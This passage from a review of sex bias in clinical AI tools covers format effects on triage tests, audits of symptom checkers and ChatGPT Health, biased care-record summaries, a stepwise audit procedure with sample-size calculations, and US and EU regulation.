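A smaller dental study also found no significant effect of gender. *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026) combined 15 descriptions of gum disease with 42 patient profiles. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to reply with only a stage (severity) and a grade (risk of progression). Five of the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous to make any bias more likely to appear.

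The paper concludes that both models are neutral, but this pilot can't establish that. Each of its three gender groups had 14 profiles, or 70 answers per model on the ambiguous cases, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The profiles also varied in ethnicity, age, income and access to care, and the study reports no repeats of the same prompt. Gemini gave the right stage and grade in only a third of the clear cases, so finding no significant gender effect doesn't make it a good diagnostic tool.

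### Fixed options and free text

No clinical study appears to have changed both the patient's sex and the answer format while keeping everything else the same. Several have changed the format alone, starting from a disputed test of OpenAI's consumer health tool.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) told the model to choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department), even if it would normally ask questions. The advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the answers to emergency cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format contributed by giving the same 60 basic cases to six general-purpose models. The models received each case in its original wording and rewritten in a patient's own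 style, and answered each version in two formats, a required letter and free text. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters for scoring.

| Case wording | Answer format | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
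| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The emergency figures come from only four cases, but they show how scoring can create apparent errors. For a patient with symptoms of a diabetic emergency, the free-text answers advised checking glucose and ketones, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scoring models often recorded this advice as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the answering models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose D every time.

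In a separate asthma case, requiring models to answer with a letter had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the emergency letter in only four of 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free-text answers but never chose the letter, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. A fixed format can therefore make the same model's advice look more urgent in one case and less urgent in another, so the gap Wong reported could be larger or smaller in free text.

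A second study suggests that the required answer format has its effect when the model is about to answer, rather than while it reads the case. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same 60 cases. A simple classifier trained on that activity could identify the emergencies almost perfectly while the model was reading the case, whichever format the prompt required. The classifier did worse just before the model picked a letter. Requiring a letter lowered accuracy in the smallest model and raised it in the other two, though one of those increases could be due to chance.

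The format may therefore affect how a model turns its interpretation of a case into an answer more than the interpretation itself. If that also holds for sex bias, changing the answer options could change the gap between its answers for women and men without changing how it interprets their symptoms. The study didn't vary the patient's sex, so this remains a hypothesis.

Outside medicine, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* measured gender bias in several formats. The table covers the ambiguous questions from the BBQ benchmark. A score of 0 means no net bias, and 100 means the model always chose the stereotyped answer.

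| Model | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Multiple choice gave the highest bias score for every model, which supports Wong's suspicion that fixed options enlarge bias. But how much bias fell in free text varied widely between models, and Mistral went from the most biased to the least. On the rating scale, the models often strongly agreed or disagreed with statements they had no basis to judge, but their bias scores were low because stereotyped and opposite answers cancelled out.

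The order of the options also mattered. On questions that used words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending only on that order. A hospital that rearranges its list of triage options may therefore need to repeat its bias test.

Free text can also contain bias that a fixed answer doesn't show. In the demographic-prefix test from *Beyond Accuracy*, an automated judge checked the models' explanations and raised 3,128 flags for possible stereotypes, such as assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or whether she takes her medicine. The number is unreliable because 1,932 of the flags fell into a catch-all category and no clinician checked them. But a clinician who reads such an assumption may act on it even if the model's answer is the same for everyone.

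### Follow-up questions

Tests that require a single reply in fixed fields don't let the model ask questions, as an unsure triage nurse would. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of free-text answers asked the patient something, and 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. Wong suggests that such questions could reduce sex bias. In the headache case, for example, the patient's weight and medications would give the model something other than sex to base its diagnosis on.

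*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested triage at five points in nurse-patient conversations and found that what patients said after describing their main complaint didn't improve the models' ratings. If a model picks idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) as soon as it reads "25-year-old woman", her later answers may not change the diagnosis.

Longer conversations can also reveal differences that don't appear in a single reply. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) took non-medical decisions in which the models had given every speaker the same negative answer, then challenged that answer over four more turns. The models changed their decisions more readily for some speakers than others, depending on age and gender, and the gender difference was larger in GLM-4-Voice than in Qwen2.5. In triage,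 the equivalent would be a model that tells both a woman and a man to wait but changes its answer sooner when the man objects.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receives answers researchers have written in advance. In a test of sex bias, the scripted answers for the woman and the man would have to match. The model might still ask the two patients different questions, for instance about anxiety in one case and smoking in the other, so researchers would need to compare the questions as well as the final advice.

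## Tests of live health products and real care records

Researchers who call a model directly can script the patient's answers, choose the instructions and send each case a hundred times. In a health product, the company has already set the instructions and sampling settings, usually without publishing them. Testing these products comes closer to what patients and staff experience, but researchers often have to type in the cases by hand, which keeps the tests small.

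### Three symptom checkers

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, tested Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI on 25 and 26 March 2026. They entered four invented cases into each product, once for "John" and once for "Jane", both in their forties, making 24 sessions in total. All three products collect the patient's sex on an intake form, so the names probably had little effect.

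The table shows where each product ranked the diagnosis that the case was meant to suggest. Isabel gives only a ranked list, Docus adds a verbal probability, and Ada adds a numerical one.

| Case | Isabel: man / woman | Docus: man / woman | Ada: man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with chest pressure | 1st / 3rd | High / High | 1st, 50% / 1st, 40% |
| Heart attack without chest pressure | 3rd / 1st | High / Moderate | 3rd, 6% / 5th, 3% |
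| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 2nd / 2nd | 2nd / 1st | 1st, 30% / 3rd, 10% |
| Panic attack | 18th / 18th | 1st / 1st | 1st, 40% / 1st, 40% |

The intended diagnosis came out lower for the woman in five of the 12 comparisons, lower for the man in two, and level in five. If neither sex were favoured, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each session only once and always entered John first, so they can't separate an effect of sex from run-to-run noise or the order of testing. They call their findings hypothesis-generating.

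One of the two results against the man is also doubtful. Isabel ranked a heart attack third when he had no chest pressure, but its top-ranked diagnosis was a tear in a coronary artery, which can cause a heart attack.

The Docus result for the same case is more worrying because the advice changed too. Immediate medical attention was "crucial" in John's report, while prompt evaluation was "important" in Jane's. Both reports justified their probabilities by stating that heart trouble can cause unusual symptoms, "especially in males" in John's and "especially in women" in Jane's, yet the danger was rated lower for Jane. A patient who saw only one report would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

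The symptom checker Ada may not depend on a prompt or a temperature setting. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (2022) describes Ada's algorithm as a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each disease is from stored probabilities that link diseases, symptoms and patient characteristics. If Ada still works this way, its makers would have to change those probabilities to remove a sex difference.

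A lower starting probability of heart attack for women could explain Ada's results in the two heart cases, but not in the lung-clot case, where Ada gave the woman a 20% probability of heart attack and the man 10%. Ada's follow-up questions are another possible source of the differences. In the panic case, for example, it recorded chest pain in detail for Jane but only tense chest muscles for John, although both had started with the same description.

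### Real patients with heart attacks

Counterfactual pairs use identical symptoms, so they can't show whether a product does badly on symptoms more common in women. An earlier study covers this gap by using real patients. In *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024) entered the details of 100 consecutive heart attack patients, 76 men and 24 women, into eight free symptom checkers. The figures below are averages across the checkers, one of which gave no triage advice.

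| Result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack listed first | 49% | 46% |
| Heart attack in the first three | 76% | 63% |
| Heart attack in the first five | 82% | 67% |
| Urgent care advised | 85% | 76% |
| Atypical symptoms: heart attack listed first | 31% | 10% |
| Atypical symptoms: urgent care advised | 61% | 34% |

Of the four overall comparisons, only the one for the first five diagnoses was statistically significant. The published p-values match a test that treats the men's and women's results as if they came from two separate sets of checkers. The share of cases in which a heart attack was listed first ranged from 6% to 85% depending on the checker, and in such a test this variation could hide a real gap between the sexes.

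The gaps for atypical symptoms are large, but they come from only 11 men and five women. The 34% for urgent care is 12 of 35 answers. The women in the study were also eight years older than the men on average, so age may account for some of the differences. One checker had no question about the patient's sex, so any gap in its results must have come from something else in the record. It is unclear from the study what role, if any, AI played in these checkers, so the results are better evidence about the danger of atypical symptoms than about language models.

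### ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

The largest product test with a published comparison of women and men was of ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the test from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after the product's launch. They made 16 versions of each of their 60 cases by varying the patient's sex, race and access to care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms.

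The test did not detect a difference between the sexes. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for women (17.0%) and 16 of 112 for men (14.3%). In cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 22 of 240 answers for women (9.2%) and 18 of 240 for men (7.5%).

These results are compatible with both no bias and serious bias. The odds ratio for inadequate advice was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds for women could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for men. The observed gap of 2.7 points is larger than Gemini's net gap in the Boston triage study. Detecting a 2.7-point gap would take roughly 1,300 pairs if 12% of them flipped, and this comparison had 112.

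The comparison also depends almost entirely on two illnesses, because 33 of the 35 inadequate answers were about asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 28 of 32 asthma answers, which left little room for a difference between women and men. The main test included chest pain on exertion but no clear heart attack. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 answers, for both sexes.

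Ramaswamy and colleagues could not see or change the model's temperature. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini in thinking mode and listed the browser, region and dates in their supplement. They started a new conversation for every case to keep one case from influencing the next. Their list of settings doesn't mention ChatGPT's memory, which can carry information between conversations, so a repeat of the test should record whether memory was on.

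*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026), a reply to the study, shows how much a product can differ from a model called directly. The researchers could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they sent some of the original prompts to models through the developers' APIs. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 versions of the asthma case that gave only symptoms and history, whether the patient was a woman or a man. ChatGPT Health had done so for one of the 16 in the original study, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for seven in the reply.

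The comparison doesn't show what caused ChatGPT Health's failures. GPT-5.2 is a different model from GPT-5 mini, it ran with extended reasoning, and it didn't receive whatever instructions OpenAI adds to the health product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the original study also couldn't separate the model's ability from the product's configuration, because it tested one fixed product.

OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that bases its answers on medical literature, made different errors on the same 960 prompts. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that it rated 12.5% of emergencies too low, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. But it recommended overly urgent care for 68% of patients who could have stayed at home. It also declined to rate the urgency in 65 answers, all for less urgent cases without test results or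 examination findings. The prompts varied the patient's sex, but the published abstract gives no separate results for women and men.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports another test of OpenEvidence, using 100 emergency cases with 20 different social and demographic labels. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment stayed much the same across the labels, but its advice on mental health screening varied widely. OpenEvidence recommended screening in 9% of answers when the case had no label, in 22% to 24% for transgender patients and in 47% for Black transgender women. The figures don't compare women with men, but an audit of urgency alone would have missed these differences.

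### Summaries of care records

Care services also use language models to summarise long records for staff. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of older people in one London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. The records were real, but Rickman ran the models directly rather than testing a live product.

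Llama 3 wrote a copy of each description with the person's sex reversed. Rickman left out texts about domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and kept 617 pairs in which both versions had the same number of sentences and words. Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), Gemma (Google, 2024), BART (2019) and T5 (2019). Each model ran at six maximum-length settings, producing 29,616 summaries in total. All other settings, including temperature, stayed at their defaults.

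Two programs scored how positive each summary sounded. Rickman dropped a third because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently. On both scores, Gemma's summaries were significantly more positive about women, by 0.042 and 0.007 on scales from 0 to 1. A more positive summary can be a disadvantage here because councils allocate care according to need.

Counts of words show where the difference came from:

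| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects how Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", but began the man's with the man and his condition. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma rarely invented diagnoses for either sex, so most of the difference came from leaving out women's problems or describing them vaguely.

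Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men in tone, themes or individual words. It used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men. This null result makes the Gemma result more credible. The tests on total word counts treat words from the same note as independent, which could have produced false positives, but then some should have appeared for Llama 3 as well. Rickman also found the same pattern in both models on about 400 invented notes.

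The two older models gave mixed results. BART, for example, ended one woman's summary by saying she made unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference isn't statistically significant, but Rickman points out that even one such remark could influence a care worker.

Summary length was the only setting that Rickman varied within each model. Longer limits changed the overall tone of the summaries, but the sex gap did not vary significantly with the limit. For a council using Gemma, switching models would therefore be more promising than asking for longer summaries. The study can't show whether a different prompt or temperature would have helped, and both 2024 models are far behind current ones.

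### Tracing a difference to its cause

An audit of a live product measures the combined effect of all its parts, including those missing from experiments on the bare model. That combined effect is what matters to patients, but it doesn't show people trying to fix the product what caused a difference. Docus's two reports could differ because of its model, its hidden instructions, the way it inserts the patient's sex, or chance. Repeating the sessions could rule out chance, but only someone with access to the product's settings could change the other three factors one at a time.

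Updates make even repeating the audit difficult. Khan and Paasche-Orlow published their results more than six months after their two days of testing, and none of the three companies discloses its update history. If a new audit found no difference between John and Jane, the company might have fixed the fault, an unrelated update might have removed it, or the original difference might have been noise. Khan and Paasche-Orlow suggest that future audits use repeated sessions and, ideally, the companies' update logs. Rickman's experiment is much easier to repeat, because anyone can download the same models and use the published code and invented notes.

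TechTarget reports that a newly announced OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions correctly on a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The earlier findings on triage and mental health screening may not apply to this model, and its exam score doesn't measure sex bias.

No operator of a health product appears to have published both its full configuration and an audit of sex bias. OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT comes closest, but it did not test triage. Without the configuration, a hospital can't tell whether an audit covers the version it is about to buy.

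### Effects on clinicians' decisions

No published study appears to have traced a sex difference from a model's output to a clinician's decision about a patient. Khan and Paasche-Orlow did not test whether users would act differently on the two Docus reports. Rickman argues that a man described as having a "complex medical history" may seem to need more help than a woman described as living in a town house, but did not show the summaries to care workers.

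The effect could be smaller than the difference in wording suggests, because a care worker normally meets the person before deciding on services. It could be larger if the summary determines who gets an early visit. OpenEvidence acknowledges a similar limitation in its own benchmark results, which TechTarget says come from models working without human involvement.

Researchers could use Rickman's invented notes to test whether differences between male and female summaries affect care decisions, without exposing anyone's records. They could randomly give care workers either the male or the female summary of the same note, then ask how soon they would visit and how many hours of care they would expect to provide. Some workers should also see the full note, to show whether reading it removes any difference. Testing summaries from both Gemma and Llama 3 would show whether choosing a model with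 less biased wording leads to fairer decisions.

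## What safer configuration for clinical use requires

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for configuring a clinical model to treat women and men fairly. The eight steps below combine findings about single settings. Some follow from how the software works and hold for any model, while others are based on one study or one patient case.

### 1. Decide where sex should affect the output

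Before any testing, the clinicians who run the service should write down, for each complaint it will handle, what the patient's sex should be allowed to change in the answer. For lower abdominal pain, sex should change the answer, because a woman may need a pregnancy test. For symptoms that suggest a heart attack, sex should not change the advice to seek emergency care, although it may slightly change the order of the possible diagnoses. Where the risk differs between the sexes, the clinicians can choose one level of risk above which the service tells patients of either sex to seek in-person care.

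This step doesn't need experimental support, because without such a list nobody can tell a biased answer from a medically sound one. Wong's headache test had this problem.

The clinicians should also set their limits before they see any results, because a hospital that adjusts its limits later without disclosing it could make almost any model pass. Young and Matthews set theirs in advance, but after a pilot with two models they replaced one criterion because both models already met it. That criterion was the gap in how often women and men got the two most urgent ratings. They disclosed the change.

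### 2. Stop the model from guessing the patient's sex

If a record doesn't state the patient's sex, the software should leave that field empty, and the system message should tell the model not to fill it in. The answer format needs options for missing information, such as "not stated" for sex and "cannot judge" for urgency. The software can then reject any answer that gives a sex when the record doesn't, or gives a different sex from the one recorded.

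All four models in the Oxford experiment abstained in more than half of their answers when given the option, which is good evidence that the option reduces guessing. There is no evidence yet that it makes diagnoses fairer. Tsintsiper and colleagues point out that a model that always abstains gives no information, so every abstention has to reach a member of staff within a set time. The service should also count abstentions separately for women and men in case one group waits longer.

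The configuration can also include follow-up questions for the patient. "Could you be pregnant?" gets a more useful answer than "Are you a woman?", because pregnancy is what changes the care. This design is reasonable, but no clinical study appears to have tested whether it reduces sex bias.

### 3. Rate urgency separately from the likeliest diagnosis

The most likely cause of a headache may be harmless while a less likely one is dangerous, so urgency should depend on the worst plausible cause. A service can first ask the model only how soon the patient needs care, then ask for possible diagnoses in a separate request. That way, the model can't use a diagnosis it has already written to justify a lower urgency.

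The evidence for this step is weak because it comes mainly from Wong's single headache case. The written diagnosis explained only part of the gap in that case, so separating the two answers might not remove the whole gap. A model that reasons before it answers could also settle on a diagnosis without writing it in the answer. A hospital can check whether separating them helps by running the same counterfactual pairs through both designs and comparing the net gaps.

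### 4. Fix the configuration and record it

A useful record lets another person send the model exactly what the service sends. It should contain:

- the model's full version name and the serving provider
- the complete system message, and the template that inserts the patient's details
- the answer format, including the order of the options
- the temperature, top-p and reasoning effort, or a note that the model doesn't accept them
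- the maximum answer length, and what the software does when a request fails

The recorded version name should include a date where the provider offers one. Tsintsiper and colleagues recorded dated versions of the Claude and GPT models they tested, but for DeepSeek's model they recorded only the general name "deepseek-chat", which a provider can reassign to a newer model. Failed requests should also be recorded, because the software may retry them or switch to a backup model. In Young and Matthews' extra Gemini runs, more than 20,000 requests failed temporarily before every record had a rating.

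The evidence of an effect on sex bias is strongest for the choice of model. In several experiments, models given the same cases and instructions differed in the size of the sex gap, and sometimes in its direction. Comparing two or three candidate models is therefore a better use of a hospital's time than rewording the prompt for one. The evidence on answer format is moderate and comes mostly from outside medicine. The evidence on the serving provider is suggestive, and no experiment has isolated the effect of reasoning effort on sex bias.

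Tsintsiper and colleagues recommend conservative, well-documented temperature settings that favour reproducible answers. Documenting every model setting, not just temperature, is sound advice. At a low temperature, staff see fewer random differences between answers, and auditors need fewer repeats to find a consistent error.

A low temperature makes answers more reproducible, but it can also widen a small gap between women and men. The Oxford results can't rule this out because they have no same-sex baseline. If a model still allows the temperature to be set, the hospital should measure the net gap at two or three settings and choose a low one only if the gap doesn't widen.

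Taking a majority vote over several runs carries the same risk. Suppose a model recommends emergency care 55% of the time for a man and 45% for a woman. A vote over five runs changes these figures to about 59% and 41%, widening the gap from 10 points to about 19. If a hospital uses voting to get steadier answers because its model doesn't accept a temperature setting, it should test the voted answers rather than single runs.

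### 5. Measure the noise, then the effect of sex

The hospital should test the exact configuration it will use with patients, through the same provider. It should first send a set of cases twice, unchanged, and count how many answers differ. With 500 cases, as in Young and Matthews' check on Gemini, two changed answers put the true rate of such changes between about 0.05% and 1.4%. The hospital should run the same check on a noisier model before interpreting its flip rate.

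The hospital then sends the model pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, in random order so that neither sex always goes first. This step is well reasoned, but a paired test can't reproduce a real encounter. The Boston cases, for example, left out how the patient looked, breathed and walked, which a triage nurse would notice.

The cases should also match the hospital's own patients. Young and Matthews deliberately sampled all five urgency levels about equally, so level 1 patients made up 16.8% of their cases but only 5.9% of the emergency visits they drew from. Equal sampling helps researchers study rare emergencies, but to estimate how many of its patients a bias would affect, a hospital has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is.

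#### Results by specialty

An overall figure can hide a bias concentrated in a few complaints. DeepSeek's directional ratio was 2.15 overall but 9.1 for chest pain, 3.9 for neurological complaints, 2.4 for abdominal pain and 2.0 for breathing problems. This is good evidence for Tsintsiper and colleagues' advice to audit by specialty.

The paper's own specialty results are too thin to guide such an audit. Lung medicine and endocrinology each had only 20 answers per model, from two vignettes run ten times each. The paper is also inconsistent on cardiology. Its results section reports that every model always labelled those cases male, but its discussion reports that the models often labelled them female. A hospital's audit needs many different cases in each specialty.

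#### How many pairs a test needs

Only the pairs that flip show which sex is worse off. If the directional ratio is R, the share of flips that go against the woman is p = R ÷ (R + 1), and without any bias it would be one half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level, a test needs roughly this many flips:

flips = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

For Gemini's ratio of 1.34, p is 0.573. The numerator is 1.396 and the denominator is 0.073, which gives about 370 flips. If 12% of pairs flip, the hospital has to test 370 ÷ 0.12, or about 3,100 pairs. DeepSeek's larger ratio is much easier to detect.

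| Directional ratio | Share of flips against the woman | Number of flips | Number of pairs at a 12% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 (Gemini, all complaints) | 57% | 370 | 3,100 |
| 2.15 (DeepSeek, all complaints) | 68% | 57 | 470 |
| 9.1 (DeepSeek, chest pain) | 90% | 12 | 100 |

The last row uses an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for so few flips. A small hospital that can't afford a full audit could still find a severe bias in chest pain cases by testing about 100 pairs.

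Random flips increase the number of pairs the test needs. If they doubled Gemini's flip rate to 24% while the net gap stayed the same, the number would rise from 3,100 to about 6,200. Testing several specialties separately also requires more pairs. With eight specialties and a Bonferroni correction for the extra comparisons, detecting a ratio of 2.15 takes about 93 flips in each specialty, which requires 775 pairs per specialty, or 6,200 in total.

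These numbers are for finding a bias, and a test that finds none doesn't prove that a model is fair. To show that it is, the hospital should calculate a 95% confidence interval for the net gap and check that the whole interval lies within the hospital's limit. At a 12% flip rate, about 4,600 pairs would be enough to estimate the gap to within one percentage point.

### 6. Test a remedy on that model, and check accuracy too

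A fairness instruction is easy to add, but its effect is unpredictable. In the Boston study, the same instruction reduced Gemini's bias, hardly changed DeepSeek's, and was followed by a new bias against men in GPT-4.1-Nano. These results are strong evidence against adding an instruction without testing it. The hospital should run the pairs with and without the instruction and keep it only if the net gap shrinks.

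Blinding reliably removes the effect of the label itself, but some of the Boston models lost a lot of accuracy when blinding also removed the patient's age. A hospital should therefore keep the age, remove the sex and name with ordinary software rather than a second model, and skip blinding wherever step 1 showed that sex matters.

Young and Matthews also describe a third remedy, which is to rate each patient twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and use the most common answer. If the two ratings differ, neither is more common, so a hospital would need another rule, such as taking the more urgent rating. Because every patient is rated both ways, the final rating can't depend on the patient's recorded sex, apart from random variation.

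Under the baseline prompt, this rule would raise DeepSeek's rating for about 8% of the women and 4% of the men, compared with rating each version alone. It would also double the number of requests and send some patients to urgent care unnecessarily. There is no evidence yet on whether it improves care.

Each remedy needs an accuracy check, because a model can be equally inaccurate for women and men. Gemini agreed with the Boston staff more closely than the other four models, yet under the baseline prompt it assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients staff rated level 1. The check should count missed emergencies and false alarms separately for women and men, preferably against ratings by a panel of experts.

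### 7. Repeat the test after every change

A change can be a new model version, a different provider, an edited sentence in the system message, a reordered list of options or a new line from the patient's account. It can also be a new default setting, even if the hospital's own code stays the same. There is ample evidence that such changes can alter answers, but no published study appears to have measured the sex gap in one clinical product before and after an update.

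Cloud providers can change a model without notice. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) recalls its author's 2024 proposal to detect such changes by rerunning a fixed test every night. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of generative AI medical devices, but the idea is easy to adopt. Suppose a hospital sends the same 500 cases each night to a model whose answers normally change 10% of the time. About 50 answers should differ from the originals each night, and the number should usually fall between 37 and 63. If 90 differ one night, something has probably changed, and the hospital could then repeat the full test with pairs.

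The hospital should keep some of its test cases private. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote new vignettes so that the models could not have seen them in training, then published them so that others could repeat the work. Newer models may have trained on them, so a good result on those 50 cases is now weaker evidence than it was.

### 8. Keep a clinician responsible

A named clinician should make the decision, and should see the patient's original words as well as the model's answer and have enough time to disagree with it. Tsintsiper and colleagues want health services and consumer platforms to send urgent or high-risk questions to human care. They also recommend transparent prompts, statements of uncertainty and links to evidence, so that people don't mistake a model's output for clinical advice.

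Human review is sensible for many kinds of error, but sex bias is hard to see in a model's answer about one patient, so review can't replace the tests in steps 5 and 6.

Recording how clinicians change the model's ratings can provide further evidence of sex bias. For example, if nurses raise the rating for 9% of women and 4% of men, the model may be underrating women. The difference could also reflect the nurses' own bias, so an independent clinician should reassess a sample without knowing the patients' sex.

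### Whether to use general-purpose models at all

Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that their results don't support using general-purpose models to guide diagnosis or treatment. They attribute the bias to training and think configuration brings only incremental improvements. The lasting remedies they identify are better training data, models that learn to abstain instead of guessing, and systems built for clinical use that meet the standards of evidence for patient care.

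Their experiment only partly supports such a broad conclusion. It didn't determine which of the differing diagnosis lists were wrong, compare the models with clinicians, or separate the effect of sex from noise. OpenBioLLM's sensitivity to demographic labels in *Beyond Accuracy* also suggests that a specialised model isn't necessarily fairer. The Oxford team lists a comparison of general and medical models as future work.

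One argument for supervised use is that care without a model is also biased. If a doctor tends to overlook heart disease in women, a model that lists it as a possible diagnosis might help, even if the list is imperfect. The doctor can also examine the patient and reject a poor suggestion.

US device policy permits some uses of this kind. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat software as a medical device if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't primarily rely on them, and if it meets three other criteria. One of the agency's examples is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest diagnoses for the professional to review, revise and finalise. Another drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, based partly on their age and sex.

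The FDA regulates software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is regulated, while one that estimates long-term risk may not be. The FDA also treats software that advises patients directly as a device.

In an intermediate design, the language model talks to the patient but fixed rules make the decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as working this way. If a woman and a man give the same answers, the rules will produce the same decision for both unless they mention sex. But the model could ask the two patients different questions or record their answers differently, so it would still need testing.

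This legal material is not evidence that supervision makes care fairer. A trial could test this by giving clinicians the female or male version of the same case, with or without the model's advice, and comparing the sex gap in their decisions. Until someone runs one, the Oxford team's position is the stronger one for an app that gives patients urgent advice with no clinician involved. It is less convincing for a slower, narrower task, such as suggesting diagnoses before a clinic appointment, if the model has passed its audit and a doctor can check every suggestion.

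### US non-discrimination law

The most direct legal duty on US hospitals comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The current regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), forbids discrimination on the basis of sex, among other grounds, through "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers any tool a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it includes a general-purpose model.

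Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. An app that inserts "female, 54" into a prompt has such an input. Blinding a tool to sex might take it outside the duty to look for these inputs, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. A health app that gets no federal money, directly or indirectly, may fall outside the rule.

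The rule doesn't mention prompts or temperature. The closest official advice is a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). It suggests testing a tool before use to see whether its output varies with its measurement of sex, which is what a counterfactual pair tests.

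The letter also lists factors the office may consider when it judges a hospital's efforts. These include the hospital's size, whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, and whether it "adapted or customized the tool", which could well include writing a system message. To reduce the risk, the office suggests that hospitals have staff who can override a tool, audit tools under real conditions, keep a register of them and disclose them to patients, but it doesn't require any particular measure.

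The duties to identify and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision confirms that the other provisions, including these duties, remain in force. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against sex discrimination that the ruling did not affect.

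### FDA guidance

The FDA's criteria for decision support software don't refer to prompts or sampling settings either. To meet the criterion on independent review, the agency recommends that developers describe the data behind a tool, so that a professional can judge whether the data represent the patients, including by sex. It also recommends that developers describe how well the tool performed in clinical validation, and that the output identify missing or unexpected inputs. A blank sex field would be one example. These are recommendations, so a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

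A discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026 addresses configuration much more directly. According to Innolitics, it proposes evaluating the product "as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the underlying model alone. That would include the system message and sampling settings. The proposed tests would involve repeating runs, paraphrasing questions, reordering the input and measuring performance in different groups of patients. Both missed emergencies and unnecessary escalation would count as failures. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should handle changes that a model's developer makes.

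The paper creates no duties yet. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it left sample sizes open for comment. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how to write the requirements from which pass marks would follow. Step 1 is meant to fill that gap for sex bias.

### European, British and international rules

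The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If the instructions specify a prompt or setting, deployers must use it.

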